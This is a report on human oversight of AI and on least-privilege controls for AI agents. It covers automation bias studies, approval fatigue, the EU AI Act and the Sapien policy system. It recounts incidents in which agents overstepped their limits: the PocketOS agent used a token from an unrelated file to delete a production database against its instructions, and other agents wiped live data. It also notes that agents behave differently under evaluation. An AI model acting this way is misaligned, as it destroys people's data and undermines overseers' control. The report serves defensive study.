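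The choice of overseer also matters. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), organisations usually choose either experts in the subject or people trained to detect AI failures. A pharmacist knows which doses are dangerous but may not know that the model does badly on patients whose weight isn't recorded. A specialist in AI failures may know about that weakness but not which doses are dangerous.

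### A reviewer's own mistakes

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions and 2% of them are harmful errors. A reviewer who catches 60% of the 200 errors leaves 80. If the same reviewer also overturns 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions, that adds 98 new errors. The total number of errors falls only from 200 to 178.

Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is

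e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f,

which is lower than e only when e > f / (c + f). For this reviewer, the threshold is 0.01/0.61, or about 1.6%. If the developer improved the system so that only 1% of its decisions were wrong, the reviewer would leave 40 of the 100 errors and add 99, for a total of 139. A reviewer who helps with a mediocre system can therefore make a good one worse.

That comparison treats all errors as equally harmful. If the original errors are overdoses and the new ones are mostly delays that do a tenth as much harm, review reduces the harm from 200 units to about 90. A hospital would need to know c, f and the harm of each kind of error to judge whether its reviewer helps, but it usually knows only how often the reviewer overturns a decision. In this example, the reviewer overturns 218 decisions and is right about 120 of them.

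### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people, AI systems and the two combined. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Differences were measured as *Hedges' g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for sample size. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

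The effect of combining people with AI depended on which was better at the task alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, participants used AI that was right 73% of the time. When they classified pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. When they looked for fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This complicates oversight, because a hospital has most reason to buy a system when it outperforms the staff who would oversee it.

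Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely new set of studies (1,955 results from 420 papers). People again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outperform about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

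Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. They also outperformed people working alone by a wider margin when the AI explained its output, although explanations had made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. Neither pattern establishes a cause, because the experiments differed in many other ways. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

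These are average results, though, and a pharmacist who slightly lowers a dosing system's accuracy but stops every tenfold overdose still protects patients.

### Following wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. It can lead people to act on bad advice. Bengio and colleagues note that it can also lead people to overlook problems the machine does not flag.

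*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, run from June to August 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors were given unmodified recommendations, while the rest were given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

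Reviewers scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with the error-free advice scored 84.9% on average and those with the flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group chose the right leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases and the second in 76.1%. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If both groups reasoned equally well in those three, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points in reasoning scores would be about 23 points in the cases where the second group's advice was flawed.

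The trial had no group of doctors working without ChatGPT, so it does not show that doctors would have done better without it. The gap between the two groups may come partly from good advice helping the first group, and not only from bad advice misleading the second. The sample was also small, and few products are wrong in half of all cases.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped, but even the very experienced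 group gave a wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

Better AI may also make its users less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua, in which recruiters with a higher-quality AI examined résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. In the formula above, c can fall when e falls, so a hospital cannot assume that its pharmacists will catch the same share of errors after the AI is upgraded.

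Automation bias is stronger in some settings than in others. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a defendant would reoffend. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that did find it among such experts had much weaker evidence for it.

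A trial in real clinics suggests the same thing. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the notes apart, so the doctors were probably not copying the chatbot. The researchers did not plant any dangerous recommendations, so the trial does not show how the doctors would have responded to one.

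### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who relies on AI for long enough may lose the ability to do the task without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect at four Polish clinics that introduced AI to highlight polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. After its introduction, the AI was switched on or off at random by examination date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

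The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one *adenoma*, a precancerous polyp, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

Only the days after the introduction were randomised, so another change at the same time could explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas. Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested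 the doctors might have changed their habits instead. The consequences for patients are uncertain too. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, was almost the same in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per examination).

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and in 27.2% after the researchers removed it. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of patients before they used AI, 39.5% while they used it and 36.3% afterward, but the difference between 31.9% and 36.3% disappeared after adjustment.

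The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. But they counted only larger polyps and might have missed a decline in finding small ones. A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline over three years in doctors' performance when they worked without AI, but improvement with practice might have hidden a loss. The Polish result is still a concern for a hospital that wants its doctors to notice when AI misses a polyp, because those doctors would be using AI every day.

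### A trial in which oversight worked well

Sweden's MASAI trial is the strongest evidence that radiologists and AI can work well together. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial, according to Lund University, AI gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for them.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results on *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Among 105,934 randomly assigned women, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 with standard reading, or about 82 women and 93 women, according to HealthDay's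 *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). AI-supported reading met the trial's goal of being *non-inferior*, meaning not worse than standard reading by more than a margin set in advance. The difference of 11 women is too small to show that AI support prevents interval cancers.

AI-supported mammography screening had significantly higher sensitivity than standard reading, which had a sensitivity of 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, epocrates reports. Earlier analyses had found that AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026).

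This is consistent with the mammography experiment in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues chose the errors and made them common, while MASAI measured a whole screening programme, in which the AI might be wrong less often and a second radiologist read the riskiest scans. It is unclear from MASAI how often the radiologists corrected the AI. But the trial does show what a health service needs to know, which is that radiologists and AI together were at least about as safe as the system they would replace.

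### Approval fatigue

A programmer working with an AI agent may have to approve hundreds of commands a day. *Approval fatigue* occurs when people see so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its programming agent accepted 93% of permission requests, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

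People who accept almost every request are not necessarily careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would accept 99.9% of commands. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on code in a test environment. During each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

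Fatigue explains the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why five in six testers accepted the command when they were still fresh. The testers may have cared less about the code than developers care about their own, though they knew that someone was evaluating them. Real users also give up oversight voluntarily. According to Anthropic, 62% had at some point turned off permission requests or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests off. AuthorizationBench, by contrast, simulates a user who is always attentive.

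Anthropic's alternative, *auto mode*, has a second model check the agent's riskier actions. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Adding human review would have raised the total only to 943, because the testers caught just six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they should have caught about 16.

The model did less well on actions that agents had actually attempted. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had done more than its user wanted, such as deleting remote branches of a project. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the comparison, because auto mode lets customers run agents for longer without interruption. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

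### What European law requires

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems, a category that includes many used in medicine, hiring and policing. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system safely. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

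Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and the developer must state the system's accuracy in the instructions. Article 72 requires the developer to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after it goes on sale. These two duties and human oversight depend on each other. A pharmacist cannot decide how closely to check a dosing system without knowing how accurate it is, and monitoring can reveal errors that the pharmacist misses.

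None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to Leaseurope. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the technical standards and the national bodies for checking compliance were late. Machinery will follow its own regulation. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to it, including those of Article 72, by August 2028, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

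The amendment also weakened a general duty on training. Developers and users of AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. Even the old duty would probably not have secured good oversight through training alone, since the doctors in Pakistan followed wrong advice despite 20 hours of training.

### Can oversight make matters worse?

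Article 14 of the AI Act describes what overseers must be able to do, but sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that such rules can do harm. Green surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of algorithms in the public sector, including an early draft of the Act. These policies assume that people can detect an algorithm's mistakes, but most of the research Green reviewed suggests that they cannot do so reliably.

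If that is right, an oversight rule can do harm. Governments may justify using a faulty or controversial algorithm by giving a person the final say, even though this does not correct the algorithm. Washington State, for example, lets agencies base high-impact decisions on facial recognition if those decisions are subject to "meaningful human review". When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the decision. In the hospital, managers might buy a dosing system they know to be unreliable because a pharmacist checks every order, and then discipline the pharmacist who misses an overdose.

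Green proposes *institutional oversight* rather than leaving decisions to algorithms alone. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after approval.

The argument depends on whether human oversight is bound to fail or fails because organisations do it badly. The MASAI trial counts against the view that it is bound to fail. But MASAI was a large trial that tested an arrangement before its wider adoption, which is close to what Green asks for. Most organisations that use human oversight have no such evidence.

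One reply to Green is that better interfaces can reduce automation bias. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on evaluations by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

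The trial cannot separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The gain may also be larger than a hospital would see, because other models can probably recognise an error that a researcher has planted more easily than one of ChatGPT's own, which they might also make. A green light on a wrong answer could make automation bias worse.

Selective review gives people fewer cases and more time for each. Suppose a filter selects 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions in the earlier example, and these contain 150 of the 200 errors. With more time, the reviewer catches 80% of the errors in this group, or 120, and overturns 1% of the 850 correct decisions. That leaves 80 original errors and adds about nine new ones, for a total of about 89, half as many as when the reviewer looked at everything. But nobody sees the 50 errors that the filter missed, and if the filter is overconfident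 about one group of patients, those patients lose the protection of human review.

Anthropic's figures suggest that people consider larger, less frequent decisions more carefully. Users rejected 39% of the plans that its agent proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They surely rejected some plans because they preferred a different approach rather than because they saw a danger.

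An independent second judgement can also help, depending on what happens when the reviewers disagree. The table shows a hypothetical case in which two reviewers each catch 60% of errors and wrongly overturn 1% of correct decisions, and their mistakes are unrelated. In the last column, an original error counts as one unit of harm and an error introduced by the review counts as a tenth of a unit.

| Arrangement | Original errors left | New errors | Total errors | Harm |
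|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| One reviewer | 80 | 98 | 178 | 90 |
| Two, either can overturn | 32 | 195 | 227 | 52 |
| Two, both must agree to overturn | 128 | 1 | 129 | 128 |

If all errors are equally bad, the hospital should require both reviewers to agree before overturning a decision. If the original errors are much worse, it should let either reviewer overturn one. Article 14 applies a similar idea to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features. In most cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which makes sense if the main danger is arresting the wrong person.

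Reviewers' judgements are independent only if each reviewer forms their own separately. A second pharmacist who sees that the AI and a colleague have both approved an order has less reason to check it closely. The hospital could ask pharmacists to write down a dose before they see the AI's recommendation, but they would then do most of the work that the system was supposed to save.

The most direct reply to Green is to test the reviewers. A hospital could slip known errors into the pharmacist's queue, as Anthropic did with its testers, and count how many get through. To measure a catch rate of about 60% to within ten percentage points, it would need about 90 planted errors. It should also measure how often the pharmacist overturns correct orders, because someone who rejects everything would catch every planted error. The tests need a later safeguard so that a planted overdose can never reach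 a patient. Staff who know about the tests may be more careful than usual, which would make the results better than in normal practice but might also make patients safer.

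## How does least privilege limit the harm an AI agent can do?

*Least privilege* means giving a person, program or AI agent only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. An agent without permission to delete patient records normally cannot delete them, even if it misreads a request, loses an instruction or obeys an attacker. The principle gives much less protection against harm that an agent can do with the permissions it needs.

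### Why permissions cap the damage

The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They wrote that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. They therefore had safety in mind as well as security.

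Suppose a hospital's agent does 50 tasks a day, and once in 10,000 tasks it issues a command that would wipe the drug database. If it has permission to run that command, the hospital will lose the database about every 200 days. A model ten times as reliable would wipe it about every five and a half years. Taking the permission away prevents the loss altogether, and the hospital doesn't have to know why the agent goes wrong or rely on a reviewer to notice the command in time.

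An agent's permissions limit how much harm it can do in a single action. Better training and clearer instructions make harmful actions less likely, but this limit falls only when someone removes the most harmful actions from those permissions. Least privilege aims to make forbidden actions impossible, whereas AuthorizationBench tested whether agents would refrain from them.

The limit holds only under two conditions. A has to contain everything the software allows, which may be far more than the owner believes. The hospital also has to consider permissions together, because actions can combine. An agent that can both read patient records and email anyone can send the records to a stranger, even though an agent with only one of those permissions is fairly limited.

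### What this means for an agent

Suppose an agent prepares repeat prescriptions for one ward. The easiest way to install it is to give it a doctor's login, which gives it all of the doctor's permissions. Least privilege replaces that login with narrower controls. Most of them appear in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

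The agent first needs its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys. The hospital can then give it fewer permissions than any doctor has, tell its actions apart from the doctor's in the logs, and revoke its access without locking the doctor out. The hospital also needs to know who is asking the agent to act, because a receptionist who can get it to change a prescription in effect has the agent's permissions. Security engineers call this the *confused deputy* problem.

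The system next limits the agent to a list of allowed tools, such as looking up a patient, reading a drug chart and drafting a prescription, and refuses everything else. A list of forbidden tools would be weaker because it covers only the dangers somebody has thought of. Most of the agent's tools should be read-only. An agent with read-only access to a drug chart may misread it and write a bad draft, but it can't change the chart for everyone else.

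The hospital can limit the *arguments*, the values that the agent passes to a tool, for tools that have to make changes. It might accept draft prescriptions only for patients on this ward, for drugs they already take, and at doses up to the licensed maximum.

Permissions should also expire. Programs usually prove their permissions with a *token*, a string of characters that works like a key. If an agent needs a token for ten minutes but the token stays valid for a year, it is usable for more than 50,000 times as long as the job requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete.

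Software outside the model has to check each action as the agent attempts it. If a hospital checks permissions only when the agent starts up in the morning, and a patient leaves the agent's ward at noon, the agent can still change that patient's prescriptions in the evening. The check has to be outside the model because the agent may ignore or lose a rule that exists only in its instructions.

For riskier actions, the agent can propose an action and a separate program can carry it out. For example, an agent can draft a prescription, but only the second program can submit it, and only after a pharmacist has signed it. This adds little protection if the second program accepts whatever it receives.

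Finally, the hospital needs backups that the agent cannot reach, stored in a different account under credentials that the agent never has. If the agent deletes data, these backups can turn a permanent loss into a few hours of disruption. The agencies advise the same separation for logs, so that an agent cannot erase the record of what it did.

### The PocketOS database deletion

On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The next day, the company's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

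The agent was doing a routine task in the company's *staging environment*, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, or block of storage, at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. The deletion required a token, which the agent found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token for adding and removing web domains, and Crane did not know that it could also delete volumes. This volume held the *production* database, which customers were using. The agent deleted the volume in nine seconds with a single request, and Railway's software did not require confirmation.

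The backups seem to have been lost at the same time, because Railway kept them in the volume they were meant to protect. Crane wrote that the latest backup he could recover was three months old. On the Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that no longer had any record of their bookings.

Railway gives a different account of the backups. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also had disaster backups at another site. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive stepping in, and Crane confirmed this. The customers had a chaotic weekend but got their data back.

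Crane and Railway also disagree about whether a token's access can be limited. Crane wrote that every Railway token has, in effect, full control. Abdelwahab replied that customers can limit a token to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project. The token in this case covered the whole account, the widest access possible, because the process for creating it did not make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because as Abdelwahab describes them, these tokens differ in how much of an account they cover, not in which operations they allow. A token for the staging environment could not have touched the live database, but one for managing the live system's domains might still have been able to delete its storage.

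| What happened | Control that would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| The agent found a token in an unrelated file | Access only to the files its task needs, with no tokens among them |
| The token was still valid | A token that expires once the domain change is done |
| A token made for domains could delete storage | A token limited to domain operations |
| An agent working on the test system reached the live one | A token limited to the staging environment |
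| Railway deleted the volume at once | A person's approval, or a delay in which someone can undo the deletion |
| The same request made the backups unavailable | Backups in a separate account, under another credential |

None of these controls would have stopped the agent from choosing to delete a volume, but any of the first four would have prevented that choice from affecting the live database. PocketOS had a written rule in the agent's instructions against running destructive commands unless the user asked, but the agent ran one anyway.

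When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whatever happened. The controls in the table work even if nobody knows the cause.

Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions that programs request, matching the delay it already had for deletions people request through its dashboard. A delay suits deletions because keeping the data for two more days harms nobody, but it would not suit an insulin pump, where a late dose could harm the patient.

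### Mistaking a live database for a test one

Three months later, another agent wiped a live database using access its owner had given it. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells the developer's own account. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and fix problems by itself.

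The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing databases, to compare two versions of a database's structure. The command uses a *shadow database*, a disposable copy on which Prisma tries out changes, but the agent gave it the address of the live database. According to Prisma, the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without requiring confirmation. The website lost the contents of all 22 tables, including its users and reviews. The developer could recover most of the information from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild the site.

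At PocketOS, the agent used a token that nobody had meant it to have. In this case, the developer had not restricted the agent's access, so a better-designed token would have helped only if the developer had chosen to use it. The command, "migrate diff", was also harder to recognise as dangerous. It sounds like a harmless comparison, and a filter for words like "delete" and "drop" would have let it through.

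Read-only access to the live database would have prevented the wipe. The agent needed write access to repair the database's structure, but the developer could have given it that access on a copy and then personally applied the tested changes to the live database. Antipov likewise recommends separate test databases, read-only access by default, and confirmation before any command that changes the structure or deletes data.

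Prisma's manual already warned users not to give the same address for the main database and the shadow database. According to *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), version 8 of Prisma has no shadow database. Removing it follows Guide 51, which ranks a change to the design above a warning in the manual.

Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reported that an agent from Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. In September 2026 an agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*. That is more than 400 files a second, too fast for a person watching to prevent much of the loss. With a limit of ten deletions a minute, the agent would have deleted fewer than 20 files in that time.

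### Low-risk tasks and staged autonomy

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An organisation should start with little access and little autonomy, extend both as it learns how the agent behaves, and take them back after failures.

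The agencies want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval. Their examples include resetting a system, deleting critical records and sending data out of the network. Agents should not be able to change their own permissions. The agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and requiring a person's approval as well when the stakes are high. An agent that is unsure should stop and pass the matter to a person.

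They do not define "low-risk", and the PocketOS case shows why this matters. A routine task on a test system would have looked low-risk to almost anyone, but the token made it dangerous. An organisation therefore cannot judge a task's risk from its description alone, because the risk also depends on everything the agent can reach while doing it.

The advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks is also hard to reconcile with the advice on approving high-stakes actions. Perhaps the agencies mean that a low-risk task can include an occasional high-stakes step. Or they may expect organisations to use agents for riskier work anyway, since they note that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence. They support their recommendations with imagined scenarios rather than tests or incident counts, so the guidance relies on expert judgement and does not estimate how much harm each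 control prevents.

Under staged autonomy, an agent's record with its existing permissions reveals little about how it will use new ones. Suppose the hospital sees its agent draft 300 prescriptions without a dangerous error, and then lets it submit prescriptions directly. An agent that can only read and draft will never delete anything, even if it is inclined to. The hospital should try each new permission on a copy of the system before granting it on the real one. Even that may not be enough, because the agencies warn that agents sometimes behave differently during an evaluation.

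### Rules that the model cannot override

A prescription agent does the same job every day, so the hospital can write its rules once. A general-purpose assistant is harder to restrict, because the right permissions change with each request. It should be allowed to send money when the user asks it to refund someone, but not when the user asks for a summary of the inbox.

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a system from Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst that writes new rules for every task. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and the manuals for the available tools, then writes the rules. Ordinary software checks every action against them. The model does not see emails or web pages when it writes the initial rules, so their contents cannot influence those rules.

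Suppose the user asks the agent to refund the person who sent money last week. A plain list of allowed tools would have to include reading transactions and sending money, and the agent could then send any amount to anyone. Sapien can require the agent to read the transactions first, and then allow a payment only if the recipient sent money last week and the amount appears in that week's records. If the agent tries anything else, Sapien blocks the action and reports which rule it broke, so the agent can try again.

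Some requests, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", depend on information the agent has not yet found. In this case, Sapien first allows the agent to read the list, then writes the remaining rules. It uses a language model to answer questions that ordinary code cannot, such as whether an email is a fair summary of a document.

Two earlier systems, Progent and CaMeL, work differently. Progent checks each action against rules about tools and their arguments, but the rules do not cover the order of actions. According to Tiffany and colleagues, Progent adapts during a task by having a language model revise the rules based on what the tools return, which exposes that model to whatever the results contain. CaMeL fixes the sequence of steps before the task begins and also controls where data may go. Tiffany and colleagues say that this suits only single requests, whereas Sapien's policies let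 the agent choose among different ways to do a task. Sapien is their own system, so their comparisons may be somewhat unfavourable to the other two.

They tested Sapien on 97 short tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark and 108 longer ones from Toolathlon, which gives agents more than 600 tools. For comparison, they ran agents with no policy and agents with a list of allowed tools for each task. The ranges in the table cover four models. The figures for long tasks come from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

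| | No policy | List of tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks lost, out of 97 | – | 0–2 | 1–5 |
| Attacks ruled out, short tasks | 0% | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Attacks ruled out, long tasks | 0% | 32% | 65% |
| Average time per long task | 548 s | 577 s | 679 s |

On the long tasks, Sapien's success rate was within 4% of the rate for an agent with no policy. All four models attempted a random 20 of these tasks, completing 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 of 80 without it, a difference too small to show that Sapien lowers the success rate. Sapien more clearly slowed the agents down. Long tasks took 24% longer, and short tasks slowed by a larger percentage, mostly because writing a policy takes a while.

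The figures for attacks come from an unusually strict test, in which the researchers assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely and checked whether any sequence of permitted actions would achieve the attacker's goal. The results are also relevant to accidents, because an outcome that no permitted sequence can produce cannot happen by mistake either. But 65% is a share of the 212 attacks the researchers devised, and different goals would have given a different figure, so it is not the probability that the hospital would escape harm.

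When Sapien made an agent fail, the policy was often based on a false assumption about the data. One policy was written for a hotel called "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed it as "London Luxury". On short tasks, the agent could rarely find another way to finish, and 11 of the 20 runs in which Sapien blocked an action failed.

Finer rules can also be less restrictive than coarse ones. In one task, the user asked the agent to carry out a to-do list that turned out to require an email reply. The list of allowed tools excluded email because it could leak data, so the agent failed. Sapien allowed email, but only to the person who had sent the to-do list.

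### Harm within the permitted scope

A permission system cannot prevent harm that an agent can do through the same actions its task requires. One goal Tiffany and colleagues gave their imaginary attacker was to make a summary of interview feedback describe a rejected job candidate as a "strong hire". The agent needs permission to write the summary, and a rule about tools cannot establish whether the summary is true. Attacks that depend on meaning, like this one, made up 84% of the attacks on long tasks that Sapien failed to rule out.

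The same thing can happen in the hospital without an attacker. In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) describes an agent that prepares a medication order from an outdated list of the patient's drugs. The agent has permission for every step, but the order may still be dangerous. Zabolotnii proposes adding mandatory checks on the evidence, such as whether the list is current and whether a qualified clinician is free to review the order. If any check fails or its result is unknown, the agent cannot go ahead, even if everything else looks good.

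Zabolotnii tested such checks on files that a coding agent proposed to write. Another company's model wrote 124 artificial cases without seeing the checks. The checks missed 35 of the 79 faults in those cases. The method can only catch faults that somebody has written a check for, a limit it shares with any list of known hazards.

Least privilege also does nothing to prevent some kinds of harm. A chatbot that tells someone with a severe asthma attack to see a doctor tomorrow has used no tool, so restricting its permissions would not have prevented this. Denying an agent permission to act can also do harm if a patient needs that action. An agent that notices an overdose but has no permission to stop the pump can only raise an alarm, which helps if someone is there to hear it. The hospital might reasonably let the agent stop the pump but not start it, although this is wrong for drugs that a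 patient cannot safely go without.

An agent may also exceed its permissions by exploiting flaws in the software that enforces them, as Andrew's agent did with the gym's booking system. As models get better at finding such flaws, what an agent can do depends more on the quality of the software around it and less on the permissions its owner wrote down.

### Permissions that are hard to predict

Granting exactly the permissions a task needs requires knowing in advance what the task will involve. This is feasible for repeat prescriptions but not for "handle my inbox", which could justify almost any use of email. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that Sapien gives such a request a broad policy. They suggest asking the user to be more specific, but the current system does not do this.

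Language models are not reliably good at choosing permissions either. Zabolotnii describes a study in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed while granting sensitive ones that it did not. Telling a model to be more cautious would not fix this, because it would then leave out even more of the permissions the task needs.

General-purpose tools make the problem worse. When an agent uses a tool that sends money, software can check the amount and the recipient. When the tool runs any program the agent writes, software has to check the program itself, and it is very hard to work out in advance everything a program will do. Tiffany and colleagues switched off the tool for running Python code in their long tasks and had Sapien specify which shell commands the agent could use, so their results are a poor guide to programming agents with an unrestricted command line, like the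 one the PocketOS agent used to send its request.

An organisation can avoid some of this by replacing general tools with narrow ones. For example, it can give the agent a tool that only restarts the test server, rather than a command line. That takes work, and it removes some of the flexibility that people use agents for.

### Permissions that outlive their purpose

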